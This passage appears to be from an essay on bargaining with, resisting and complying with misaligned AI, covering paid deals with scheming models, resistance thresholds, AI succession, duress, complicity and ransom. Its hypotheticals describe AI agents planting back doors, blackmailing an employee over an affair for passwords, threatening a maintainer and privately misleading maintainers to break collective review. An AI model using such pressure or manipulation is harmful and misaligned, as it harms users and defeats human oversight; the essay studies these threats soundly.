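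AIs are poorly placed to detect lies, however. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* calls their position "very vulnerable", because people control so much of what AIs remember and perceive. In Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*, Alexa Pan, who studies such deals at Redwood Research, describes a worry that developers have an incentive to trick AIs into revealing misalignment, which would make AIs wary of any offer. Many safety tests put models in simulated situations without telling them, and developers would have to abandon these tests if they stopped lying to AIs altogether. They could instead promise never to lie about payment, but an AI would still have to work out whether a given offer was part of a test.

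A better answer is for the developer to give the money to an independent foundation before the AI does anything, so that the developer can't save money by cheating. The AI then has to trust the trustees more than the developer. Redwood Research acknowledges that the law isn't designed to bind trustees to an AI's interests, so it also recommends choosing trustees who care about the mission.

A lie may also force developers to offer more in later deals, because future models can learn from their training data how people treated earlier ones. If a broken promise reduced an AI's trust from 50 to 20 percent, the share it required would rise from 20 to 50 percent at the same chance of success. This is a weaker reason for honesty if developers think they are making their last deal or can keep the lie secret.

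The strategy-stealing argument is therefore a good reason for an AI to reject a bare promise, but it is much weaker when the developer has already given up control of the money.

### Knowing what a model wants

An offer changes an AI's behavior only if the AI wants what is offered. Redwood Research lists several kinds of AI that might be easy to satisfy, including one that wants a limited form of well-being, one that cares about a present-day cause such as animal welfare, and one that has moral scruples about taking what it wants by force. But a developer that can't tell whether a model is misaligned is unlikely to know which kind it has.

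Pan thinks developers don't need to settle whether an AI has inner experiences, only whether it responds to incentives. They could offer different rewards and see which ones change its behavior. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of Anthropic tried something like this with Claude 3 Opus. They let the model object to tasks and offered up to $4,000 for causes it chose. Transformer reports that the model took the deal more than 75 percent of the time, and the researchers donated the money. Acceptance alone doesn't show that the model wanted the donation, since it may have objected only because it had permission to.

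It is also unclear who has agreed to a deal. A developer may run thousands of copies of a model at once, and a promise made in one conversation need not bind the rest. Redwood Research suggests training the model on documents about the deal so that every copy learns the terms. But a model might accept in one conversation and be unable to keep the agreement in others, or might accept without ever having schemed. Redwood Research would probably address this by paying only if the model was in fact scheming and able to help.

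### Payment that makes the AI more dangerous

Paying an AI in money or computing power could help it attack later. Suppose an AI would certainly turn hostile without a deal, and its attack would have a 10 percent chance of success. If paying it in advance lowers the chance of hostility to 50 percent but raises the chance of success to 20 percent, the risk of a successful attack is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, the same as with no deal.

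Salib and Goldstein take this problem seriously because the rights they propose would let AIs accumulate wealth. In their model, an AI without rights would attack anyway, so at worst rights delay the conflict. They concede that delay can be harmful, since people who could have defeated the AI at first might be helpless against it later. This matters a great deal if the AI is still weak, because an early attack with a 10 percent chance of success is much less dangerous than a later one with a 60 percent chance.

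Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to any rights given to AIs. The law could forbid AIs to improve their own abilities without human oversight or to invest in weapons or political influence, and could require them to report how they use computing power. Courts would base penalties on how much a violation helped the AI escape control, even if it had not yet harmed anyone. Salib and Goldstein would also deny AIs any general right to privacy, to copy themselves or to improve themselves. They conclude that AI rights, where they make any difference, are more likely to reduce the danger than to increase it. This conclusion depends on regulators being able to detect violations, which AIs may be better at hiding than people are at finding.

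A smaller deal can avoid much of the problem by offering the AI something that gives it little power, such as a donation to an animal charity or a promise to store the model's files. Computing time that it can use without supervision could make it much more powerful.

### Payment that rewards being dangerous

In the model, the more likely an AI is to succeed in an attack, the more it can demand. This gives it a reason to exaggerate its chances or to become more dangerous. If it threatens to attack unless people meet its demands, giving in may encourage other threats. A reader of Redwood Research's blog raises a related worry, that an early scheming AI might exaggerate the danger from its successor to get a better deal.

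People can reduce this incentive by paying for help instead of restraint. For example, they can pay for a reported security flaw according to how serious it is, regardless of how dangerous the AI that found it is. But if the software maintainer paid an AI agent for every bug it reported, the agent could plant bugs and then report them, so she should pay only for bugs in code that the agent had no part in writing. A developer that pays models for revealing their own sabotage has no such simple rule, because the reward could encourage sabotage. The developer could keep the payment well below what an honest model could earn by reporting other problems.

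### Terms that survive distrust

Deals are most reliable when neither side has to believe much of what the other says. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* recommends prioritizing deals that people can verifiably complete in the near term, instead of trying to make their long-term promises more credible.

The timing of payment determines who bears the risk.

| Timing | Risk to people | Risk to the AI |
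|---|---|---|
| Payment before delivery | The AI keeps the money and does nothing | Little |
| Payment after delivery | Little, if they can check the work | People keep the work and don't pay |
| Money with a trustee until delivery | The trustee accepts bad work | The trustee rejects good work |

Suppose the maintainer wants to buy 100 bug reports from an agent for 1,000 credits of computing time. She could buy five at a time and pay 50 credits after checking each batch. If she didn't pay, the agent would lose only one batch of work, and if the agent sent worthless reports, she would owe it nothing. Whoever cheated would also risk losing the remaining trades, which gives both a reason to be honest. That reason disappears with the final batch if both know it is the last, which is why Salib and Goldstein's model also needs trade with no fixed end.

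A series of small payments can build trust. Suppose an AI initially thinks the people it is dealing with are equally likely to be honest, and always pay, or to be cheats, who pay half the time. After three payments, the odds are 8 to 1 that they are honest, and the AI's estimate of the chance that they will make the next payment has risen from 75 to about 94 percent. The share it requires at a 10 percent chance of success therefore falls from about 13 percent to about 11 percent. But a patient cheat would make all the small payments and refuse the large one, so keeping every payment small is safer than using small payments to prepare for a large one.

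Small steps protect people only if they can check what they receive. Bug reports work well because each can include a test that fails when the bug is present, and the maintainer can write the repair herself. If she bought finished repairs instead, one could pass every test and still contain a back door. By the earlier figures, that back door would lose her 200 points, far more than she could save by withholding payment for a batch.

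Some of the most valuable promises an AI could make, such as not to sabotage safety research or try to take over, can't be checked in this way. Redwood Research hopes that later tools will reveal whether an AI kept such promises, and that the prospect of payment will give it a stake in people remaining in control. This works only if the AI believes that those tools will work and that someone will still be willing to pay. Until the promises can be checked, people should restrict and monitor the AI as though it had promised nothing. Those controls also make an attack less likely to succeed, which reduces the share that people need to offer.

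## If resistance will probably fail, is it rational to give up?

People can bargain with a dangerous AI only while they have something it wants and might not be able to take by force. An AI that expects to win may just say that resistance is useless, as the software maintainer's agent does when it says its code will be in the project by Friday regardless. Giving up is rational if submission is worth more than a small chance of winning, which it sometimes is. But a low chance of success isn't enough to justify giving up, and the claim that nothing anyone does will matter depends on an ancient fallacy.

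### The idle argument

Cicero, in *de Fato* (*On Fate*, 44 BC), records an argument that a sick man has no reason to call a doctor:

1. If he is fated to recover, he will recover whether or not he calls a doctor.
2. If he is fated not to recover, he will not recover whether or not he calls a doctor.
3. One or the other is fated.
4. So calling a doctor is useless.

Its ancient name was the idle argument, because anyone who accepted it would do nothing all their life. Cicero notes that it works just as well without fate, if one says instead that "the man will recover" has always been true or always been false. Bailly points out in *Brennan Chapter 16*, a set of course notes, that it applies to just about any future event. It would show equally well that looking before crossing a road is pointless.

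The standard reply comes from Chrysippus, a leading Stoic, who believed that everything happens by fate. He distinguished simple facts from compound ones. If Socrates is fated to die today whatever he does, that is a simple fact. If Laius is fated to father Oedipus, that is a compound fact, because he can't do so without sleeping with a woman. Likewise, a wrestler fated to compete at Olympia must also be fated to have an opponent, and a sick man may be fated to recover because he is fated to call a doctor. The first premise is then false, since "he will recover" doesn't imply "he will recover whatever he does".

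The ancient philosopher Carneades rejected the reply as too hasty. He argued against fate directly, saying that if earlier causes fixed everything, nothing would be in our power, but some things are. *Alexander of Aphrodisias' Lazy Arguments against Stoic Determinism* (2022) defends a later version of the idle argument as a successful objection to the Stoics. Even if this objection succeeds, it counts against their theory of fate and doesn't give a patient a reason to avoid the doctor.

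The agent's forecast about Friday also leaves out how much the maintainer's reviewing changes the odds. Suppose the code has a 95 percent chance of getting in if she stops reviewing and an 80 percent chance if she continues. It will probably get in either way, but reviewing makes that 15 percentage points less likely. If a back door in the code would lose the project 200 points, her reviewing prevents an expected loss of 30 points, which could easily justify the effort.

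Sometimes the outcome is fixed. If the agent already controls the server, nothing she does about the submission will keep the code out. Resistance can still be worthwhile for another purpose, such as warning the project's users.

### How likely success has to be

A calculated surrender doesn't involve this fallacy. The person accepts that her choice matters and judges that submission is the better bet. Let V be the value of successful resistance, S the value of submission, F the value of failed resistance, and p the chance that resistance succeeds. Resisting has the higher expected utility if

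p × V + (1 − p) × F > S

Subtracting F from both sides and dividing by V − F gives the threshold:

p > (S − F) / (V − F)

The table shows the threshold in several situations when success is worth 100.

| Situation | S | F | Resist if the chance of success exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submission brings a poor but bearable life | 10 | 0 | 10% |
| The victor need not keep its promises | 1 | 0 | 1% |
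| Submission brings a fairly good life | 40 | 0 | 40% |
| The victor punishes those who resist | 10 | −100 | 55% |
| Those who fail can still surrender on similar terms | 10 | 8 | 2.2% |

With a 5 percent chance of success, a person in the first situation should give up, because resisting is worth 5 and submitting is worth 10. In the second situation she should resist, although her chances are no better. The value of submission therefore matters as much as the chance of winning. That value should be an average over what the victor might do, weighted by how likely each outcome is. A promise that would be worth 10 if kept and nothing if broken is worth only 1 if it has a 10 percent chance of being kept.

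Threatened punishment can make surrender rational even when resistance has a fairly good chance of success. But a person who can resist first and surrender later has little reason to give up at once, unless the terms of surrender will get much worse.

### Submission or nuclear war

In the late 1950s, the philosophers Bertrand Russell and Sidney Hook disagreed about whether submitting to Soviet rule would be worse than nuclear war. Failed resistance might have meant the end of humanity. The American magazine *The New Leader* published Russell's "Freedom to Survive" and Hook's "Bertrand Russell Retreats" in its July 1958 issue, according to the Russell Archives' *BRACERS Record Detail for 84936* (2004).

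In *The Autobiography of Bertrand Russell*, Russell says Hook thought Russian rule of the world would be so dreadful that human extinction would be better. Russell replied that the future may be immensely better than the past so long as people survive. As an example, he said that only a generation separated the horrible reign of Genghis Khan from the admirable reign of Kublai Khan. He admitted that Hook could have found plenty of counterexamples, and that his own preference for hope was "not a logical argument".

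Suppose life under a tyranny is worth 10, but there is a 30 percent chance that the tyranny will give way to a world worth 100. Submission then has an expected value of 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 10 = 37. If successful resistance would bring about the world worth 100 and failed resistance would mean extinction, worth 0, people should resist only if their chance of success is above 37 percent.

Russell (1961) argued in *Has Man a Future?* that dying for a good cause is noble if one's death promotes it, but merely fanatical if it almost certainly won't. He also argued that no country has the right to kill millions of people in neutral countries to preserve its own form of government. Worldview's *To the Summit-Reluctantly* reports Hannah Arendt's earlier point that a man may choose between liberty and death for himself, but not for the whole human race.

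Hook described his own position less starkly than Russell did. In a *Partisan Review* symposium, Hook (1962) called it absurd to think that the only alternatives were nuclear war and surrender, since the balance of terror might last until both sides agreed to controlled disarmament. Another contributor rejected both "better red than dead" and its reverse (*The Cold War and the West*, 1962). He thought the extreme choice might one day be unavoidable but saw no point in making it while other courses remained.

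Hook also doubted that submission would be as safe as it looked. A dictatorship that alone had nuclear weapons could order a conquered country to hand over its resistance movement or be destroyed. Hook observed that people's reasons for disarming would then be reasons to obey. A person who gives in because she can't win will be weaker when the next demand comes, so she has to consider what the victor may demand later when deciding whether to submit.

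Hook's appeal to the war against Hitler is less convincing. He asked why anyone fought if survival on any terms justifies surrender. But most of those who fought Hitler did not expect defeat to end the human species, so they had less to lose by resisting. Hook anticipated this answer and replied that the dead could complain that they were expected to fight evils the survivors found tolerable. Their complaint might be fair, but it doesn't change what the living stand to gain or lose.

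Russell's views changed with the stakes. Lackey (1984), in *Russell's contribution to the study of nuclear weapons policy*, quotes him writing in 1945 that he would prefer atomic war to universal rule by a government as evil as the Nazis. Only the United States had atomic bombs then, and Russell expected any war to be short. He was probably wrong about the length, since Lackey reports that the United States had two bombs in 1945 and no more than fifty in 1948, with little hope of delivering them on target. Someone who uses the threshold can misjudge p in the same way.

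Russell's hope for later generations also applies poorly to rule by an AI. Human tyrants die and their successors may be better, but an AI could last indefinitely with the same aims, and might have no use for the people it ruled. If the chance of recovery in the earlier example were 1 percent instead of 30, submission would be worth about 11, and the threshold for resistance would fall from 37 to about 11 percent.

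There may also be a way to refuse without fighting. Lackey describes a 1915 essay in which Russell imagined England disbanding its army and navy after training its people in passive resistance. In his scenario, Germany could occupy the country but would struggle to exploit it. By 1940 Russell no longer thought this would work against the Nazis. Passive resistance could work against an AI only if the AI needed people's work. For example, a company's staff could frustrate an AI by refusing to run its data centers, unless the AI could run the data centers itself.

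### When the AI says resistance is useless

An AI's claim that resistance is useless should carry less weight, like any claim from a speaker who gains from being believed. It may even be evidence that resistance could work, since the AI would have little reason to discourage resistance that was sure to fail.

Suppose the maintainer initially thinks there is a 20 percent chance that rejecting the code would keep it out. Suppose also that the agent would try to discourage her 90 percent of the time if her rejection would work, but only 30 percent of the time if it could get the code in without her. If the agent sends her a discouraging message, she should raise her estimate from 20 to 43 percent.

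This inference is weak if the agent sends the same message to everyone, or if her cooperation would merely save it some trouble. An honest AI might also want to spare people a pointless fight. But a strong adversary can have good reason to prefer persuasion. Hook thought the Soviet leaders believed they could win without a war and so did not want one.

The belief that resistance will fail can also be self-fulfilling. If the maintainer believes the agent and stops reviewing, the code gets merged and the forecast looks correct. She never finds out what would have happened if she had kept reviewing. Someone who has given up several times therefore can't treat those defeats as strong evidence that resisting would have failed.

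The maintainer could get better evidence by checking what the agent can actually access or how it has fared against people who resisted. They could also run a small test by rejecting one minor submission and seeing whether the code appears in the project anyway.

### When many people must decide

Self-fulfilling defeat is a greater danger when success depends on several people. Suppose a project has ten maintainers, and hostile submissions will overwhelm it unless at least six keep reviewing. Each maintainer gets 100 if she keeps reviewing and the project survives, 0 if she keeps reviewing and it is overwhelmed, and 10 if she leaves for another project, whatever the others do.

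Each person does best to do what they expect the others to do, whether that is resisting or leaving. Everyone resisting and everyone leaving are therefore both equilibria, although the first is ten times better for everyone.

A maintainer's resistance succeeds only if at least five of the other nine also resist, and resisting is rational for her only if the chance of that exceeds 10 percent. The next table assumes that the maintainers decide independently.

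| Chance that each colleague resists | Chance that at least five do | Her best choice |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.0% | Leave |
| 30% | 9.9% | Leave |
| 40% | 26.7% | Resist |
| 50% | 50.0% | Resist |

An AI could defeat this project without becoming more capable. It would only have to lower each maintainer's estimate of her colleagues' chance of staying from 40 to 30 percent. Privately messaging each maintainer that the others are about to leave might be enough.

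The maintainers can protect themselves by signing a pledge to resist that takes effect only if at least six people sign. If the signers keep their word, signing is safe because nobody has to resist with too few allies. The maintainers should also check who has signed, since an AI that can invent identities could sign several times and make the pledge take effect with too few real people.

Functional decision theory (FDT) gives a maintainer a further reason to resist if her colleagues reason much as she does, because it treats her decision as also determining theirs. Under causal decision theory (CDT), she counts her influence on them only if they can find out what she does.

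In a large population, one person's choice will almost certainly make no difference, so a selfish person may leave resistance to others. Someone who cares about other people may still have reason to resist. Suppose she has a one in 10,000 chance of changing the outcome for a million people, each of whom would gain 90 points. Her resistance is worth 9,000 points to them on average, and she would lose only 10 points if it failed.

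### Joining the likely winner

Some people may conclude that they should not just give up but help the AI, hoping it will reward them after it wins. They would be relying on the AI to keep its word when it no longer needs them.

Suppose the AI has a 90 percent chance of winning. People who stay out of the conflict get a payoff of 10 if it wins and 100 if it loses. People who join it get 30 if it wins and rewards them, 10 if it wins and doesn't, and 0 if it loses. Staying out is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 100 = 19 on average. Joining is worth 27 if a winning AI is certain to reward them, but it is better than staying out only if the chance of that reward is above about 56 percent. If the AI had only an 80 percent chance of winning, staying out would be better even if the reward were certain.

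Human victors often reward their supporters because they still need soldiers, officials and future allies, who notice how past supporters were treated. An AI would have a similar reason while it faced other opponents or depended on human workers. Once it could do without people, that reason would disappear, and no court could make it honor a contract.

The AI might instead value gratitude or promise-keeping for its own sake. An AI that controlled everything would give up little by rewarding people, so even a slight concern for them could lead it to be generous. But that concern might also lead it to treat people who stayed out of the conflict well, in which case collaborators would gain little from having helped it. They would gain much only if the AI were kind or honest enough to reward them but indifferent to almost everyone else.

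An AI that followed functional decision theory (FDT) might reward collaborators because its policy of rewarding them had helped to attract them. As with Roko's basilisk, this would hold only if people's expectations depended on what the AI would really do. Someone who watches it deceive others on the way to power has some evidence that it deceives people when doing so is useful.

### Fighting without a chance of success

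The threshold can be negative. A person who would rather resist and fail than submit should resist even with no chance of success.

Daniel Statman's "On the Success Condition for Legitimate Self-Defense" (2008) examines a moral form of this problem. Many accounts of self-defense allow a victim to harm an attacker only if doing so has some chance of preventing the attack, since otherwise it adds harm without protecting anyone. Yet few people would condemn a woman for injuring a rapist she cannot stop, or the fighters of the Warsaw Ghetto, who had almost no hope of defeating the Germans.

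Statman argues that an attack of this kind also threatens the victim's honor, her standing as someone others may not treat as a mere object. By fighting back, she can defend her honor even if she can't save her body or her life, so her resistance can still meet the success condition.

One objection is that honor seems too minor to justify killing, although it may weigh more when the attacker is guilty of something terrible. Another is that the account may appear to blame victims who don't fight. It need not blame them, because a right to defend one's honor doesn't imply a duty to do so, and people can also preserve their honor in other ways.

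Refusing to merge an agent's code harms nobody, so the maintainer doesn't need Statman's argument to justify it. The success condition matters when resistance harms people. If engineers could attack a hostile AI only by cutting power to a city, including its hospitals, a hopeless attempt would kill patients for the engineers' honor. Statman's argument concerns harm to attackers, so it gives little support to harming bystanders.

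Eliezer Yudkowsky, who devised the AI-box games and co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), applied the idea of dignity to humanity. In "MIRI Announces New 'Death With Dignity' Strategy", a post published on April Fools' Day 2022, he wrote that humanity was very unlikely to survive advanced AI. He suggested that people who could no longer motivate themselves by expecting success should try to help humanity die with more dignity, which he measured by the logarithm of humanity's odds of survival.

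Doubling the odds of survival earns one bit of dignity. Raising the chance from 0.01 to 0.02 percent therefore earns about as much as raising it from 1 to 2 percent, although the second increase is 100 times larger in percentage points. Dignity and expected utility always agree on which of two acts is better if survival is all that matters. They can disagree when a person weighs survival against something else, such as years of her own life, because dignity gives more weight to improvements in tiny chances. It is better suited to keeping someone motivated than to deciding how much to sacrifice.

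Yudkowsky also warned against desperate plans that work only if several convenient assumptions are true. Five independent assumptions, each with an even chance of being true, have only about a 3 percent chance of all being true. The security researcher Jeffrey Ladish replied in "Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs" (2022). In card games, "outs" are the cards that could still let a losing player win. Ladish thought that talk of dying might discourage people, and preferred to ask which paths to success remained. The two approaches can recommend the same work, but fewer people might be willing to do it if they are told that death is nearly certain.

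### Accepting replacement by AI

Some people argue that humans should not resist being replaced by AI, because it need not be a loss. The roboticist Hans Moravec, in *Mind Children* (1988), described intelligent machines as humanity's descendants. The computer scientist Richard Sutton argued in a 2023 talk, "AI Succession", that people should prepare for AI to succeed them instead of resisting it.

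In a 2025 interview, Sutton argued that succession is inevitable because no single body speaks for humanity, researchers will work out how intelligence functions, they will not stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. Even if all this is true, it doesn't show that succession would be good. It also leaves open which AIs would take over, when, and what would happen to the people alive at the time. Human decisions could affect all three, so concluding that those decisions are useless would repeat the idle argument.

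The stronger case for giving up is that a world of AIs could be worth nearly as much as one in which people stayed in control, if those AIs could think, feel and create at least as well as people. Preferring humans merely because of their species might then be a prejudice. If successful resistance is worth 100, failed resistance 0, and a world of such AIs 80, people should resist only when their chance of success is above 80 percent.

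The AIs' lives might well have no value. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a technologically advanced society with no conscious beings, which he compared to a Disneyland without children. If the successor world has only a 25 percent chance of being worth 80 and is otherwise worth nothing, submission is worth 20 and the threshold falls to 20 percent.

People who remain in control could also learn more about AI minds and hand over power later, while a takeover might be impossible to reverse. A supporter of succession could reply that people would never give up power voluntarily, even to a worthy successor. That is a reason to doubt that people would be fair, but it doesn't show that the AI now demanding power is a worthy successor.

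Accepting AI descendants also doesn't require accepting the death of everyone alive. Children normally succeed their parents without killing them, and someone who thinks favoring humans is a prejudice still has to take into account the eight billion people who might die.

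## When is it morally wrong to comply?

Someone who gives in to an AI may do what is best for herself but harm other people. Complying is morally wrong when it harms them more than the pressure on her can justify. Even then, the pressure may be a reason to blame her less.

Suppose the agent threatens the software maintainer with a hostile post that would lose her 50 points, and she thinks there is a 50% chance that its code contains a back door. Merging the code would do 95 points of damage on average (0.5 × 200 − 0.5 × 10). The earlier calculations counted the project's losses as her own. If the software's users bear them instead, merging is in her self-interest, although rejecting the code would do less harm overall.

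Most people think she may give her own interests some extra weight. The post outweighs the damage to the users, 100 to 95, if she may count her loss double, but not if she may count it only one and a half times. There is no agreed figure, but both the law and moral philosophy limit what a threat can justify.

### Duress as a justification and as an excuse

A person acts under duress when a serious threat makes her do something she would otherwise refuse. Duress can justify an act, which means complying was the lesser evil and so the right thing to do. For example, a bank teller is justified in opening the vault at gunpoint because saving a life matters more than the bank's money.

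Duress can also excuse an act that was wrong, because few people could have resisted the threat. Lepora and Goodin (2013), in *On Complicity and Compromise*, discuss a man who shoots a woman because somebody has threatened to kill his wife if he refuses. One innocent person dies in either case, so shooting is not the lesser evil. They still excuse him from responsibility and blame the person who made the threat more than him.

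English law is stricter, accepting duress as a defence to most crimes but not to murder, as the House of Lords confirmed in *R v Howe* (1987). The defendant had taken part in a fatal assault and said he believed he would be treated the same way if he refused. The rule is old. A judgment reproduced by Pakistan Case Law quotes an early authority as saying that a man "ought rather to die himself, than kill an innocent".

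An AI's demand may not fit this rule. An AI is more likely to ask for access to a system than for a killing, and the person complying may know only that the access could lead to deaths. If a password gave an AI a 1 percent chance of causing 500 deaths, handing it over to save one life would cause five deaths on average. The person would not intend any of those deaths, so the act would differ from murder, but it would be hard to call the lesser evil.

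An excuse is also little help to someone still deciding whether to comply. A review of Mellema's *Complicity and Moral Accountability* points out that potential accomplices want to know whether taking part would be justified. Expecting others to forgive them does not answer that question.

### Complicity

The maintainer who merges a back door helps the agent steal data, even though she doesn't steal it herself. Complicity is a contribution to a wrong that somebody else commits, and Lepora and Goodin (2017) add that the contribution need only be potentially causal. The degree of complicity depends, for example, on how close the contribution was to the wrong and whether it could be reversed.

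Lepora and Goodin make blame for complicity depend on how bad the wrong is, how responsible the helper is for her part in it, how much she contributes, and how far she shares the wrongdoer's aim. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a summary of their book, gives the formula:

blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared aim)

A person's responsibility for complying depends on whether she acted voluntarily, knew she was contributing, and knew that what she contributed to was wrong. If any of these is entirely missing, she is not responsible, though ignorance excuses her only if she could not reasonably have been expected to find out.

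Consider an employee of a bank whose AI agent has read his email and discovered an affair. It threatens to tell his wife unless he gives it the password to the customers' records. It says it wants to back them up, but he suspects that it will use them for fraud. He can work through the formula with invented scores:

1. **Badness.** The fraud would cost thousands of people their savings, so he scores it 80 out of 100. This score measures the wrong itself and does not depend on how much blame the wrongdoer deserves.
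2. **Responsibility.** The threat is serious, but he could refuse, so he scores voluntariness at 0.5. He knows what the password opens, and he could easily ask a colleague whether the backup story is true, so his knowledge counts in full. His responsibility is therefore 0.5.
3. **Contribution.** The AI would have trouble getting the records without him, so he scores this 0.8. The score would be lower if he could undo his contribution, for instance by having the bank change the password before the AI used it.
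4. **Shared aim.** He only wants to save his marriage, so this is 0.

His blame is 0.5 × 80 × 0.8 = 32. The table shows how it changes with the details.

| Situation | Voluntariness | Contribution | Shared aim | Blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0 | 32 |
| The AI could probably have got the records anyway | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 | 8 |
| He also hopes the fraud will hurt the bank | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20 | 42 |
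| The AI credibly threatens to kill his child at once | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

The scores are imprecise, but they show which judgments a manipulative AI could try to influence. It can lower his estimate of the badness by telling him that the records will be safe, lower his estimate of his contribution by claiming that it will get in regardless, and make him feel less responsible by insisting that he has no choice. He should check each of these claims as he would any claim from an adviser with something to gain.

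The formula measures only blame, so it can't settle whether the employee should comply. Lepora and Goodin hold that contributing to a wrong is wrong in itself but may be the right thing to do if it is the only way to achieve a greater good. Their book opens with a young soldier in a war-torn country asking Lepora, a humanitarian doctor, whether he should use condoms when committing rape. She said yes. According to *On Complicity and Compromise by Chiara Lepora and Robert E. Goodin*, a review of the book, Lepora and Goodin want people in such positions to recognize early that they have something to justify. The employee who hands over the password to save his child would still have reason to warn the bank as soon as the child was safe.

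Their account assumes that someone else does the wrong, but an AI may not be capable of wrongdoing. If it is no more capable of it than a dangerous animal, then giving it a password is more like opening a cage, and the employee may be the principal wrongdoer rather than an accomplice. That would make his moral position worse, though the threat could still justify or excuse what he did.

### Jim and the twenty captives

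The best-known example of preventing a great wrong by doing a smaller one comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams. In *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), a debate with J. J. C. Smart, he imagines Jim, a botanist who arrives by accident in a South American town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty random captives to discourage protest. As a guest's privilege, their captain offers to free nineteen of the captives if Jim kills one himself. If Jim declines, a soldier called Pedro will kill all twenty as planned. The captives beg Jim to accept.

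The captain is making an offer, not a threat, because the twenty would have died if he had said nothing. The offer is terrible because of the act it requires.

Utilitarianism, the view that one should do whatever produces the most well-being overall, implies that Jim should shoot. On this view, he is as responsible for a death he fails to prevent as for one he causes. Williams calls this negative responsibility and thinks it ignores Pedro's role. If Jim refuses, Pedro will shoot people for purposes of his own, not because Jim made him do it, and a captain who told Jim "you leave me with no alternative" would be lying.

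Williams's deeper objection concerns integrity, by which he means the connection between what a person does and the commitments he has built his life around. In another of his examples, George, an unemployed chemist with a family to support, opposes chemical and biological weapons. A colleague offers him a job developing them and points out that if George refuses, a more enthusiastic chemist will take it. According to utilitarianism, George should accept. Williams thinks this would require George to put aside his deepest convictions merely because other people's plans have made that the best way to increase well-being.

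A utilitarian could reply that the calculation should include George's and Jim's distress as a harm. This makes little difference in Jim's case, because his distress weighs almost nothing against nineteen lives. Williams also thinks the utilitarian misunderstands the distress. Jim feels it because he thinks killing is wrong, so a utilitarian who treats it as just an unpleasant experience is assuming that utilitarianism is correct.

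Williams thinks George should turn down the job, but that the utilitarian is "probably right" that Jim should comply. He objects that utilitarians find the answer obvious and reach it without considering the difference between killing someone and failing to stop another person from doing so. *Utilitarianism and Obviousness* (2004) replies that utilitarianism isn't obviously true, so a utilitarian can accept that its verdict about Jim isn't obvious either. In *What Pedro could do*, Woodard (2007) suggests that if utilitarianism goes wrong here, it is by overlooking Pedro's agency, since Pedro could choose not to shoot.

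An AI could put someone in a position like Jim's, but with much less certainty. Jim can see the captives and the guns, while a person at a screen may have only the AI's description. Suppose the AI threatens to kill twenty people unless the person kills one. If the AI is sincere, complying saves nineteen lives. If it is bluffing, complying kills one person and saves nobody. Complying saves lives on average if the chance that the AI is sincere is above 5 percent.

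A utilitarian who considered only this calculation would kill an innocent person even if she thought the AI was 90 percent likely to be bluffing. Utilitarians can answer that the calculation should also include the further threats that someone known to reason this way would attract. But this effect may be too small to change the result if the case is secret or unlikely to recur. Williams's complaint that utilitarianism lets other people's projects determine what one does is especially serious here, since a manipulative AI could invent whatever danger would get a utilitarian to do what it wanted.

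### The ethics of ransom

Paying a ransom is a more common way of helping a wrongdoer in order to save someone. In *Kidnapped* (2018), the philosopher Jeffrey Howard considers whether governments should pay terrorist groups that take their citizens hostage. Britain and the United States refuse to negotiate, while France and Germany have regularly paid. Howard argues that a state's duty to protect its citizens from murder obliges it to pay unless it has a strong enough reason not to. The Conversation's *Paying ransom for hostages is sometimes the right thing to do* also defends a presumption in favor of paying, which other considerations can override.

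One reason not to pay a ransom is that it endangers future victims. The World Economic Forum's *Should governments ever pay ransoms?* (2014) claims that $125 million in ransoms over six years enabled militant groups to arm more fighters, and that each payment for a Western hostage encourages them to capture another. It concludes that paying will probably lead to more deaths overall. The possible future victims also have a claim to protection, and they haven't agreed to the extra risk.

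Howard finds the danger of future kidnappings too weak a reason to override the duty to pay. One possible reply to the argument from future victims is that the hostage will almost certainly die without the ransom, while the effect of paying on later kidnappings is hard to establish. Insight Threat Intel's *Paying terrorist ransoms frayed consensus* describes a review of 20 countries that found the effect of ransom payments on terrorism unclear. This reply is less convincing when there is good evidence of further attacks. Uncertainty also doesn't make future victims' lives less valuable, so a state still has to estimate how many people it would put at risk by paying.

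Howard thinks complicity is a more powerful objection than the risk to future victims. A ransom pays for the group's other crimes, so the state that pays it contributes to them. The group can buy weapons with the money, whereas news of the payment only gives other kidnappers a motive. Howard concludes that paying is wrong unless the state can offset its contribution to these injustices.

A state that pays a ransom might offset it by spending enough on protecting the group's targets to prevent at least as much harm as the money enables. This is easier to defend if the same people bear the risk and receive the protection. If the group used the ransom to fund an attack that burned down villagers' homes, those villagers could fairly complain that the state had offset the payment by protecting a different village.

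How easily the harm of complying with an AI can be offset may depend on what it demands. A company that pays $10,000 to recover its files could also fund security for other likely targets. If an AI demands access to a server, it may be impossible to know what it will do there, and so how much protection would be enough. Howard's argument for paying starts from a duty to protect the hostage, but the maintainer's main duty is to the people who rely on her software, and she breaks it if she merges dangerous code to spare herself a hostile post.

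Howard has argued elsewhere for a duty not to make it foreseeably more likely that another person will culpably do wrong. According to Stanhope, who criticizes the argument, Howard bases this duty on respect for the other person's moral capacities. Rewarding a human blackmailer might violate such a duty by tempting him to blackmail again. An AI may have no moral capacities to respect, but rewarding it could still tempt its operators, or people who hear that its threats succeeded, to do wrong.

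### Responsibility after manipulation

People who comply under threat usually know that they are doing something wrong, while someone an AI has deceived may think she is doing right. By Lepora and Goodin's test, deception reduces her responsibility if she couldn't have known better. But she may have known from the start that the AI was manipulative and listened anyway.

Under English law, a person cannot claim duress if she voluntarily associated with criminals and foresaw, or should have foreseen, that they might compel her by threats of violence, according to LCCSA's summary of *R v Hasan* (2005). The rule applies even if she did not foresee that they would make her commit a crime, according to e-lawresources. Judges adopted it partly to discourage people from associating with criminals.

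The moral reasoning behind the rule resembles the usual view of drunk driving. A very drunk driver may be unable to control the car, but he is responsible for the crash because he chose to drink when he knew he would drive. Similarly, a maintainer who was talked into merging a back door by an agent may have been unable to see through its argument. In that case, her responsibility depends on her earlier decision to listen and on the precautions she took.

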